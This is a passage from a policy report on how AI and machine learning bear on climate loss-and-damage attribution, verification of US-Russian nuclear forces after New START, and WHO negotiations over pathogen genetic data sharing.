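Models that predict equally well can give conflicting results about the cause. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) compared six machine learning models of California wildfires with nearly equal accuracy. On 67 percent of the days with extreme fire growth, some models implied that warming had raised the risk and others that it had lowered it. The highest probability ratio for a given day was typically 4.7 times the lowest. Across all the days combined, the models gave the same direction of effect, and the final estimate attributed 17.5 percent of the current risk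 of extreme growth to warming, with a confidence interval of 10 to 27 percent.

Chou and colleagues recommend relying on such combined estimates and warn that opposing sides in a lawsuit could each pick the model that suits them. But a country seeking compensation usually wants an answer about one disaster.

### Where weather records are sparse

Poorer countries often have few weather stations and short records, which makes rare events hard to attribute by any method. Suppose the probability of a flood is 0.10 today, but with so little data, its probability without warming could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.03. The probability ratio could then be anywhere from about 3 to 20. After deadly floods around Lake Kivu in central Africa in 2023, an international team of attribution scientists could not determine the role of climate change because they had too little data.

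AI narrows part of this gap. A weather service without a supercomputer can run a modern forecasting model, and researchers can apply a method like Trok's anywhere covered by a reconstruction of past weather. These reconstructions, called reanalyses, combine observations with a physical model to estimate the weather where and when nobody measured it.

But AI can also hide the gap, because developers train most AI weather models on a reanalysis and researchers often score them against the same one. Where stations are few, a model can score well by reproducing the reanalysis, including its mistakes. Messori and colleagues cite models that did well against a reanalysis but were no better than physics-based models when both were checked against station data. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing the reference data could reverse the ranking of single-forecast models.

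In Wessel and colleagues' study, WeatherNext 2 improved temperature forecasts almost everywhere, but not in part of western Central Africa. A neural network will produce equally detailed maps of Germany and the Congo basin, so users need to know how many measurements support each one. New weather stations would help more than another model trained on the same reanalysis data.

### What the fund pays for

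The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage had pledges of $822 million by October 2026 and had paid nothing out, according to The New Indian Express's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). A country can request at most $20 million per application. The Nepali negotiator Raju Pandit Chhetri said in Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test* that donors had paid in only about half of their pledges. That left about $350 million for projects, while developing countries had requested $3.8 billion.

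The fund is meant to respond to loss and damage associated with climate change, but its founding rules set no minimum probability ratio. Governments also agreed that it would not involve liability or compensation.

Its first decision on a disaster shows that it depends little on formal attribution. On 26 August 2026, rock and glacier ice collapsed near Nepal's border with China, causing a flood that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. World Weather Attribution's *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits*, published 22 days later, did not calculate a probability ratio because the disaster was not a single, well-defined weather event. It concluded that warming had destabilised a slope already geologically prone to fail, but was not the fundamental cause.

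On 22 October the fund's board set aside $20 million for Nepal, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of rebuilding. Nepal still has to submit a proposal and have it approved. The board took 57 days to reserve the money, so an instant attribution study would have made little difference to the timing.

Some sceptics blamed geology and building in the valley for the disaster. In Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*, Manjeet Dhakal, lead adviser to the chair of the Least Developed Countries group, replied that World Weather Attribution's study had strongly linked the floods to climate change. His claim was stronger than the study's wording. Nepali officials credited the grant to diplomacy and lobbying, and there is no public evidence that the study changed any board member's position.

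Developing countries wanted the next payment to come faster. At the COP31 summit in November, a draft text included a request for the board to consider triggers that would release money soon after an extreme event. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the negotiators chairing the talks removed the explicit reference to rapid payment because countries disagreed widely. AI could help with such a trigger by forecasting or measuring a flood, and the fund would not need an estimate of how much warming had contributed to it.

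### Courts and particular emitters

Attribution matters more in disputes over liability. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The United Nations General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches this duty may owe reparation if there is a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between its conduct and the damage.

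The court divided causation into two questions. The first is whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, which science can help answer. The second is how far a particular state's conduct caused the damage, which a claimant has to establish case by case.

Some researchers have begun to trace harm to individual emitters, mostly with simple climate models and statistics rather than neural networks. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille et al., 2025) examined 213 heatwaves and attributed about half of their increase in intensity since pre-industrial times to 180 large fossil fuel and cement producers. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimated that emissions linked to the oil company Chevron had caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat. Both studies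 include emissions from fuel that customers burned. Better models can't settle whether the producer, the customer or the customer's government should be held responsible for those emissions, because that is a legal and moral question.

Stanford (2024), where Trok is a doctoral student, described his team's results as relevant to lawsuits over climate damage, but a court may decide such a case on other grounds. In May 2025 a German appeal court accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe part of the cost of protecting a distant home. It still dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE, because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1 percent.

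### Whether stronger evidence helps a claim

A calculation shows why rich countries might resist. Suppose a disaster costs $5 billion, scientists attribute a fifth of the damage to warming, and a country responsible for a tenth of past emissions has to pay a tenth of that fifth. It would owe $100 million. Ten such disasters a year would cost it $1 billion, more than all countries together have pledged to the fund. The country can afford a share of a $20 million grant, but it has good reason to reject a rule that would make it liable for the larger sum. Attribution can also remove states' uncertainty about who would pay under a liability rule and who would receive money.

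Public statements fit this account. When the board met about Nepal, the European Union's Jan Dusik said the decision did not set a precedent, and Pakistan's Ali Tauqeer Sheikh objected. In 2023 John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, told Congress that the United States would "under no circumstances" pay climate reparations. According to Hong, the final COP31 text on the fund no longer mentioned the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

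However, there is little sign that better science caused this resistance. Rich countries secured language ruling out liability and compensation alongside the Paris Agreement in 2015, when attribution was much less developed. They accepted the fund in 2022, after the evidence had improved. Attribution may have helped a little that year. Pakistan led the developing countries' negotiating group, and weeks before the summit, scientists estimated that warming could have made the heaviest rain in the country's floods up to 50 percent more intense. But the floods had also affected about 33 million people, and small island states had been asking for such help since 1991.

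Attribution can also weaken a poor country's case. In 2021 United Nations officials blamed climate change for a famine in southern Madagascar, but attribution scientists found that warming had played little part in the drought that led to it. A fund that demanded a high probability ratio might have refused Madagascar, and it would have had no ratio for the floods around Lake Kivu. Vulnerable countries therefore have their own reason to keep a strict attribution test out of the fund's rules, even as they use attribution to argue for a larger fund.

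## Systems in use and proposed: checking nuclear forces after New START

Satellites can photograph missile bases, but the pictures don't show what is under closed silo doors. For decades, Washington and Moscow had treaties that helped both interpret such pictures. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

### What New START let each side see

The treaty took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including empty launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The limit of 800 kept either country from holding a large stock of empty silos that it could quickly fill. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

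Under such treaties, each side collects most of its information with its own national technical means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. New START added several other sources. Twice a year, the two countries exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. Between exchanges, they notified each other when, for example, a launcher left the factory or moved to another base.

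Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On those visits the inspectors chose one missile. The hosts exposed its front end, with the warheads under a cover, and the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the number declared for that missile. Ten missiles a year is a small sample of several hundred, but the hosts had to declare a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick.

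Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and made its return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response, though both said they would keep to the numerical limits.

For the next three years, the United States had to assess Russia's nuclear forces without inspectors. The State Department concluded that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but it was less certain about small excesses. Its report on 2024 found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times.

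### What Washington, Moscow and Beijing want

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but he let the treaty expire and called for a new and better one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted China included in it. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

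Russia no longer wants to discuss nuclear weapons separately from its other disputes with the United States. Two days before the treaty expired, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that talks would require far-reaching changes in American policy towards Russia. China said after the treaty expired that it would not join disarmament talks for the time being because its arsenal was nowhere near the size of the American and Russian ones.

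The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members, including these three, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Its 2026 review conference failed, as the previous two had. Those two failed over issues that had little to do with monitoring: a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, and Russia's rejection in 2022 of wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied.

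Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Trump said he was already negotiating with Russia and China about denuclearisation. On 19 November he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

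The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to speak of renewed arms control dialogue, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that the United States was still not negotiating with either country.

### A plan for inspections from orbit

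Three months before New START expired, Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists published a plan for an interim agreement without on-site inspections. In the first stage, the United States and Russia would reaffirm the treaty's limits, resume their declarations and notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They need to renew that promise because the formal ban on interference lapsed with the treaty, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned it would.

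In the second stage, each side would actively help the other's satellites, through what Morić and Korda call cooperative technical means.

| What needs checking | New START | Morić and Korda's plan | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a silo holds a missile | Inspectors look inside | The host opens the door for a satellite | A cover or an inflatable could mislead the satellite |
| Where the bombers are | Inspectors read identification tags | AI counts aircraft in radar images, then sharper cameras read codes painted on them | Some aircraft may be indoors |
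| Warheads on a missile | Inspectors count the bumps | Each missile counts as a fixed number, or the host displays its warheads | Displayed warheads may be decoys |
| Warheads in storage | No inspection | Radar satellites look for traffic at the site | A few warheads could leave unseen |

Parts of the plan have a precedent in START I, signed in 1991, which required the two sides to display some weapons for each other's satellites. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticised the later treaty for dropping such cooperative measures.

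In a hypothetical remote inspection, state B has declared that 100 of its silos are empty, and state A wants to check one.

1. A chooses silo 47 and a 20-minute window when one of its satellites will pass over in daylight. It gives B six hours' notice. Crews need about 12 hours to load a large Russian missile, and probably about as long to remove one.
2. B opens the door and lights the interior. It may cover equipment that the agreement does not limit.
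3. The satellite photographs the silo. A's analysts compare the picture with images of loaded and empty silos, and search radar images from the past six hours for cranes and transporters.
4. If the silo is empty, A records that the declaration was correct. If cloud hides the interior, A asks for another window. If A sees a missile, it takes the picture to a joint commission and asks B to explain.

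Suppose B has secretly put missiles in 20 of the 100 silos, and A makes ten such requests a year. The chance that A picks an empty silo every time is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or about 10 percent, so A has a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one loaded silo. If its pictures reveal a missile only 80 percent of the time, A still has an 84 percent chance of catching B. Even three requests a year with perfect pictures would give A a 49 percent chance, more than the 43 percent that deterred the less patient state in the missile game.

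If B has hidden only two missiles, ten requests with perfect pictures have a 19 percent chance of finding one. Countries with hundreds of missiles each could tolerate this weakness, because two more would make little difference. It would matter much more under a treaty that left each side with 20.

### How much of the plan works today

The evidence is strongest for new silos. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and builders usually put many silos close together. In 2021 several teams of outside analysts used commercial satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. AI could speed up such searches, which people can already do.

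Seeing inside a launcher is harder. In one of Morić and Korda's commercial images, which has a resolution of 30 centimetres, five bumps in a submarine's open launch tubes could be either loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. American spy satellites take sharper pictures. A classified picture of an Iranian launch site that Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of 10 centimetres or finer. Morić and Korda think that with that resolution, and help from the country being observed, an observer could probably tell whether a silo was loaded. But the observer might not be willing to publish such a picture, and other governments would then have to take its word.

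For aircraft, the plan relies on radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Morić and Korda show software detecting and classifying aeroplanes and helicopters in 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base south-east of Moscow. Villamil Lopez, who helped them analyse those images, had tested similar software at five other airports. *Change detection for monitoring of man-made objects using time series* (Villamil Lopez, 2023) scores that software from 0 to 1, rewarding it for finding more of the aircraft and penalising false detections.

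| Aircraft type | Score at airports in the training data | Score at a new airport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 0.998 | No aircraft to test |
| 3 | 0.866 | 1.0 (one aircraft) |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0.043 (42 aircraft) |

The average fell from 0.935 to 0.660 at the new airport. The software still recognised the first type well but almost completely failed on the fourth. Those aircraft looked entirely different because they stood at an angle to the radar that was missing from the training images. Pulella, Sica and colleagues likewise found that the radar's viewing angle mattered more than the aircraft's shape when software had to work in new conditions (*Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, 2024).

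An agreement could fix much of this. Each side has only a few bomber bases, so developers could train the software on all of them, and the host could supply radar images of every bomber type from many angles. A spy counting the same aircraft in secret would not have that help.

The war in Ukraine has created a harder problem. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked four Russian air bases, including Dyagilevo, and American officials believed about ten aircraft were destroyed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*. Russia has also painted fake bombers on the ground. Radar would expose them because they are flat, according to TWZ's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Bases Apron*.

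Russia is building shelters at Engels, one of its main bomber bases, after decades of leaving the aircraft outdoors, according to TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers*. Under the plan, Russia would have to bring bombers out at agreed times for the United States to count, while Ukraine was still trying to destroy them. The trade-off between transparency and security would therefore involve a third country. Short display windows would reduce the danger, but Russia would have to trust the United States not to tell Ukraine when they were.

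Counting warheads is the weakest part. A satellite can count the cones on the front of a missile but can't tell a warhead from a decoy. The count still gives an upper limit, since decoys only make a country's force look larger. To hide warheads, a country would have to remove them before the display and put them back later, which it could hardly do if the other side chose the missile at short notice.

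The alternative is to count every missile of a type as carrying the same number of warheads. This is easy to verify because nobody has to check how many warheads each missile actually carries, which a country could change in secret. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and can carry eight. If each of the roughly 240 missiles counted as eight warheads, the total would be 1,920, more than New START's entire limit. Counting each as four would bring the total down to 960, but the United States could then put eight on every missile without breaking the rule.

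The plan also tries to cover weapons that New START left out. Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200, and both keep strategic warheads in storage. A radar satellite can compare the signal from the same patch of ground on two passes. If a truck has crossed compacted sand in between, the two signals no longer match along its tracks. Software could search for such changes on the roads around a bunker and alert an analyst, who would still not know whether the truck had carried warheads.

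### An older treaty and a newer idea

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited missile launchers and bombers without routine on-site inspections. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Senate never voted on the treaty, but both countries observed its provisions until 1986. They used their own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. According to Krepon, the treaty protected these from interference and banned deliberate concealment. Under its counting rules, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several.

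This is good evidence that two hostile powers can keep to limits on large, visible weapons without letting inspectors in, but weaker evidence that remote monitoring can settle disputes. Washington accused Moscow of building a banned type of missile and encoding data from its missile tests. Moscow denied breaking the treaty, and the Reagan administration cited such violations when it abandoned the limits.

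A state could also start verification without a partner. In *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig propose "demonstrative verification". The state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for checking it, and proves to anyone who can buy satellite images that it has complied.

In the paper's main example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes the location of every silo and draws up a secret, numbered list of 200 empty ones. For each entry it publishes a hash, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the entry but would expose any later change to it. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, picks two entries. The state identifies those two silos and opens one for commercial satellites to view. Nobody learns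 which of the other silos hold missiles, so an attacker would still have to aim at nearly all of them.

Suppose the state really has 150 missiles and therefore only 150 empty silos. If it fills the list by adding 50 loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25 percent chance of opening a loaded one. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 44 percent, which may be enough to deter the state from cheating.

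But the state could instead enter 50 of its empty silos twice, and then every silo it opened would be empty. The procedure picks two entries to help detect repeats, but only 50 of the 19,900 possible pairs contain one, so the chance of finding a repeat is about 0.25 percent each time, which Patton and Podvig acknowledge is small. If the state had to keep the same list for ten years, observers who compared all the revealed entries would have a better than 80 percent chance of finding a repeat. But a fixed list would prevent the state from moving its missiles between silos, which the proposal allows by letting it draw up a new list whenever it likes.

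Patton and Podvig would choose the silo a day ahead, which also looks too early. They argue that a day is too little time to remove a missile, but the 12-hour loading estimate suggests that a practised crew might manage it, so satellites would have to watch the silo in the meantime.

Even with these flaws, the idea could suit China, which has recently built about 350 silos and is thought to have loaded only around 30 of them. China could show that most were empty without admitting American inspectors or revealing where its missiles were. But it would have to want to reassure the United States, and it may prefer to keep its rivals uncertain.

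### Machine learning at the international inspectorates

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already uses machine learning to search for nuclear explosions. Its stations around the world record seismic waves, sound and traces of radioactivity. Signals from a single earthquake or explosion reach the stations at different times, so software has to work out which of thousands of signals belong together. A program called NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals, using what it has learned from past data about how waves travel and which signals each station tends to miss. In 2013, its developers reported that it missed about 60 percent fewer events than the existing automatic system. Analysts have used it alongside that system since 2018.

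Detecting an event does not always reveal its cause. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's stations had recorded two events that day, 12 seconds apart, but both were far smaller than the explosions the stations can identify, which are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that the cause could not be determined from the data, the Arms Control Association reported. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

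The International Atomic Energy Agency uses radar images to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites between satellite passes. It has also worked on neural networks that search surveillance video for movements of nuclear fuel, so that inspectors don't have to watch the rest. The agency has published little about how often this software misses something. The software can also only review video that the agency has, and in February 2026, eight months after American and Israeli air strikes, inspectors had still not returned to Iran's most important nuclear sites.

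### Missing technology or missing consent

For a treaty with limits like New START's, political consent is a larger obstacle than verification technology. Washington and Moscow kept to similar limits in the 1980s with much worse satellites. Putin's 2025 offer involved no verification, so accepting it posed no technical problem. Better image analysis would not address any of the three governments' objections. Washington wanted China included, Moscow wanted a different American policy towards Russia, and Beijing thought its arsenal was too small to limit.

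AI could still make it easier for governments to accept an agreement. When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the West wanted to defeat Russia while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. Satellite monitoring would not require inspectors to enter those facilities. In the United States, members of the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that Russia could not be trusted and that an unenforceable agreement would not make the country safer. More reliable monitoring would answer part of that argument, though it can't enforce an agreement. It might do little to persuade China if better tracking also made Beijing fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

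Technology matters more for the broader treaty that successive American governments have wanted, which would cover every warhead, including short-range and stored ones. A 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office found that the United States would probably face significant technical and operational challenges in verifying such a treaty, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023). Satellites can't count warheads in a bunker, even with better software. Inspectors would need access to storage sites that even New START kept closed to them, and instruments that could confirm a warhead was real without revealing its design.

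The three governments could use the dialogue announced in Shenzhen to test how much monitoring each will consent to. They could promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, or each could open one empty silo for a single satellite pass. Neither step would need new technology or a treaty.

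## Negotiating record: pathogen surveillance and the dispute over genetic data

Scientists need a sample to identify a new virus, and at first usually only the country with the outbreak can provide one. Other countries therefore depend on its cooperation, which they don't need to photograph its missile silos. In return for samples, poorer countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines and treatments developed from them. Governments at the World Health Organization (WHO) have spent years negotiating this exchange, and at the end of 2026 it was the last unsettled part of their new pandemic treaty.

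### From a news report to an alert

The WHO's main system for spotting outbreaks early is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which more than 100 countries also use. It collects public information, such as news articles, social media posts and official announcements. Software translates each item, identifies the disease and place it concerns, and groups reports of the same event. The WHO released a new version with more AI in October 2025. Clinic records and genetic sequences mostly enter through national systems, where other software can flag anything unusual.

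| First sign | What software can do | What a government still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Translate it, identify the disease and place, and remove duplicates | Confirmation that the cases are real |
| Clinic records | Notice more patients than usual with the same symptoms | Access to the records, and laboratory tests |
| Genetic sequence | Compare it with known viruses and flag unusual changes | The sample, and details of where and when someone took it |

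Suppose a system collects 100,000 items a day, of which 20 concern a new outbreak. A classifier that flags 90 percent of those 20 and 1 percent of the rest produces 18 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so analysts still have to decide which flagged items to pursue.

When a report looks credible, the WHO asks the government to verify it. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. The WHO then assesses the risk and may alert other countries. For the most serious events, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern.

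EIOS picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked China for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about then, but no genome was public until 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai released one without official permission. Better software might have saved a few hours at the start, but it could not have shortened the wait for the genome.

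### Why governments hold back

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories. More people had died of the disease there than in any other country. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the government's permission, and the health minister objected that Indonesians probably could not afford such vaccines.

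The dispute led to the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Vaccine makers that receive influenza viruses from the WHO's laboratory network sign contracts promising benefits in return, such as a share of their vaccines in a pandemic. This shows that companies will accept binding terms, but there has been no influenza pandemic since then to show whether they would keep them. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, points out that the contracts do not cover sequence data.

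South Africa suffered for sharing its findings. On 24 November 2021 it reported the coronavirus variant that the WHO named Omicron two days later. Britain, the European Union, the United States and others quickly restricted travel from southern Africa, although Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's report. The South African foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at sequencing.

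A calculation with invented numbers shows how AI could change this choice. Suppose a country would lose $400 million to travel bans if it reported a new variant. If it stayed silent and others found out, it would lose $500 million, because it would also lose $100 million in aid and trust. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, silence would cost $250 million on average, which is less than reporting, so the country has reason to say nothing. If AI surveillance raised the chance of discovery to 90 percent, silence would cost $450 million on average, and reporting would be the better choice.

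Guaranteed benefits can have the same effect. If countries that report received vaccines and aid worth $200 million, reporting would cost them a net $200 million, less than silence cost before surveillance improved. Unlike benefits, surveillance has a limit, because a government that fears discovery can sequence fewer samples and have nothing to report.

### The exchange in Article 12

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 provides for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, in which countries share pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for vaccines, treatments and other benefits. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to offer the WHO 20 percent of their production as they make it, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The agreement left the details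 to an annex, and countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (WHO 2026).

The IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex* (2026), which the panel steering the talks circulated in March, describes how the exchange would work:

1. A country identifies a pathogen with pandemic potential and makes a first assessment of the risk.
2. It sends samples to a laboratory in a WHO network and uploads the sequence to a database that the WHO recognises. Each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier.
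3. Laboratories pass samples only to recipients who commit to sign a contract or accept terms of use. Databases have to notify users of similar terms.
4. Manufacturers that sign contracts make annual payments and choose at least two further benefits from a list, such as training or licences for producers in developing countries.

The South Centre objects that countries would have to share pathogens but would not have to make their companies sign. A company could also read a sequence without registering, so nobody would know it owed anything. An earlier text included, in brackets, a minimum number of manufacturers that had to join before countries' duty to share took effect. That would have worked like the conditional pledge among three states.

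The Africa Group and an overlapping alliance called the Group for Equity, which together include more than 80 countries, had proposed much stricter terms in December 2025. Every database user would have to register and accept a contract. Commercial users would pay up to 1.5 percent of their gross revenue from each product that used the system. Manufacturers would also reserve 20 percent of production in an international health emergency that had not become a pandemic, and license their technology to producers in developing countries.

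High-income countries worry that rigid obligations would discourage research and investment, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026). They want sequence data to stay open and mostly prefer flexible commitments. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation, IFPMA, wanted access to pathogens and sequences to be free and unconditional. But *Comments on PABS Systems INB 9* (2024), from the NUS Centre for International Law, reports that the federation accepted mandatory commitments to donate some products and price others according to need, as long as these were separate from access.

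Countries reasonably fear that if they share a sequence first, richer countries will already have bought the vaccines, as happened with COVID-19. Companies fear, also with reason, that having to settle a contract before they can see a sequence will delay them by days when time matters most. Standard contracts signed before an outbreak would ease both problems, although governments would still have to agree on the price.

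### Two models and a missed deadline

The talks on the annex began in July 2025 and were due to finish by May 2026. Negotiators had agreed on very little text when the World Health Assembly met that month, and on 22 May it gave them another year. It also told them to develop legally binding contracts for companies to sign with the WHO. But Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that negotiators still disagreed over whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms.

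In July the Africa Group and the European Union each presented a model of how access should work.

| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | On computers chosen by the country that provides them | In open or restricted databases chosen by that country |
| How scientists use them | They send an analysis to the data and get back only results | They can download them from open databases |
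| Who registers | Everyone | Users of databases that require it |
| When a manufacturer signs a benefit contract | Before access | Before access, later, or not at all, as the provider chooses |

The hybrid model would let each country choose whether to require contracts or share openly. *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) argues that critics should compare the model with today's fragmented arrangements, rather than with an ideal system that companies might not join. Scientists already make different choices about sharing. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports that during outbreaks in 2026, Swiss-based researchers released a hantavirus sequence without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers published Ebola sequences on the same database with limits on their use.

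The South Centre replies that companies would use the open sequences and avoid the restricted ones. Suppose a virus has reached ten countries, and each is 20 percent likely to share its sequence without conditions. If they decide independently, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will do so, and a company could then ignore the other countries' contracts. A country's bargaining power would therefore be greatest before the virus had spread to other countries.

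The federated model is meant to prevent this by keeping every sequence in the system under the same rules. According to *The Federated Model* (2026), a European genomics project already runs such queries across 22 countries and returns results in 5 to 30 minutes. That would be fast enough for a single query, but a researcher who needed to run 200 queries one after another, at 15 minutes each, would wait 50 hours. The model also cannot stop a country from publishing a sequence outside the system.

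Its promise that raw sequences never leave their host is also weaker than it sounds, because the permitted results include lists of the differences between a sequence and a reference genome. A user who had the reference could often reconstruct the sequence from such a list, so the host would have to limit the results it returned.

Experience with GISAID, the main database for coronavirus sequences during the pandemic, supports parts of both arguments. GISAID requires users to identify themselves and agree to terms such as crediting the scientists who supplied the data. The South Centre cites the database as proof that contracts for sequence data are practical. Many scientists shared data there because of these terms, but others have complained about its opaque management and its power to cut off users.

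In March 2023, foreign scientists found sequences from the Wuhan market that Chinese researchers had uploaded to the GISAID database. The Chinese researchers had the data hidden again, and GISAID temporarily suspended some of the foreign scientists, saying they had broken its rules. Requiring users to register can make them accountable, but it also gives whoever runs the database power over them, so the Africa Group wants governments to set the rules jointly.

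Negotiators made some progress in the September round on what a country should do when it finds a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that countries moved closer to agreeing that it should assess the risk, notify the WHO, make samples and sequences available, and attach identifiers. But they had not agreed to make any of these steps a legal duty. Many developed countries wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others wanted to assess the risk first, because scientists might find a pathogen in a remote animal population where it posed no immediate danger.

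Negotiators met again from 2 to 13 November. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, again called access and benefits inseparable (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Indonesia, now speaking for the Group for Equity, said that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Afterwards the talks' Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments had still not finished the annex, but they reaffirmed their aim of doing so in time for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

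### What AI changes in the bargain

The main negotiating documents contain little about AI. The March draft, the European Union's model and the Africa Group's opening submission (2025) do not mention it. The federated model comes closest, because it is meant to prevent "machine scale extraction" of sequences by automated systems. The Government of Malaysia's *Submission of Text Proposal on the Annex on Pathogen Access and Benefits-Sharing* (2025) would have developers of epidemic-prediction software offer affordable access to it, but does not specify that the software uses AI.

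The central quarrel is also older than these tools, as Indonesia's refusal shows. AI could still change what each side has to bargain with.

**The value of sequence data.** Companies can already start work from a sequence alone. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the viral genome from China was published. With AI, a sequence can also help train models long after the outbreak ends. But the millionth coronavirus sequence adds much less to a model than the first sequence of an unknown virus. AI may therefore increase the bargaining power of countries that pool large collections more than that of any single country. None of the proposals estimates how much AI adds to the value of the data.

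**Tracing benefits to a sequence.** Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a note to negotiators, that a model trained on millions of genetic sequences blends them together, so nobody can prove that any one of them led to a particular drug. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that wants to separate benefit-sharing from access to data.

Suppose a drug designed by such a model earns $1 billion in a year, and its maker owes 1.5 percent, or $15 million. If the model was trained on three million sequences, an equal split would give $5 per sequence. Most of the money would go to the countries that sequence most, which are often rich. The Africa Group's approach avoids this problem by distributing benefits according to need, whichever country provided the data.

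Establishing that a company owes anything is harder. If the company uses the database itself, a contract signed at the point of access solves this, because the contract can apply regardless of which sequences prove useful. But an AI company might train a model on the data and license the model to a drug maker that has never opened the database. The March draft would require contracts from commercial users that don't make drugs, which could include the AI company, but it does not clearly cover the drug maker.

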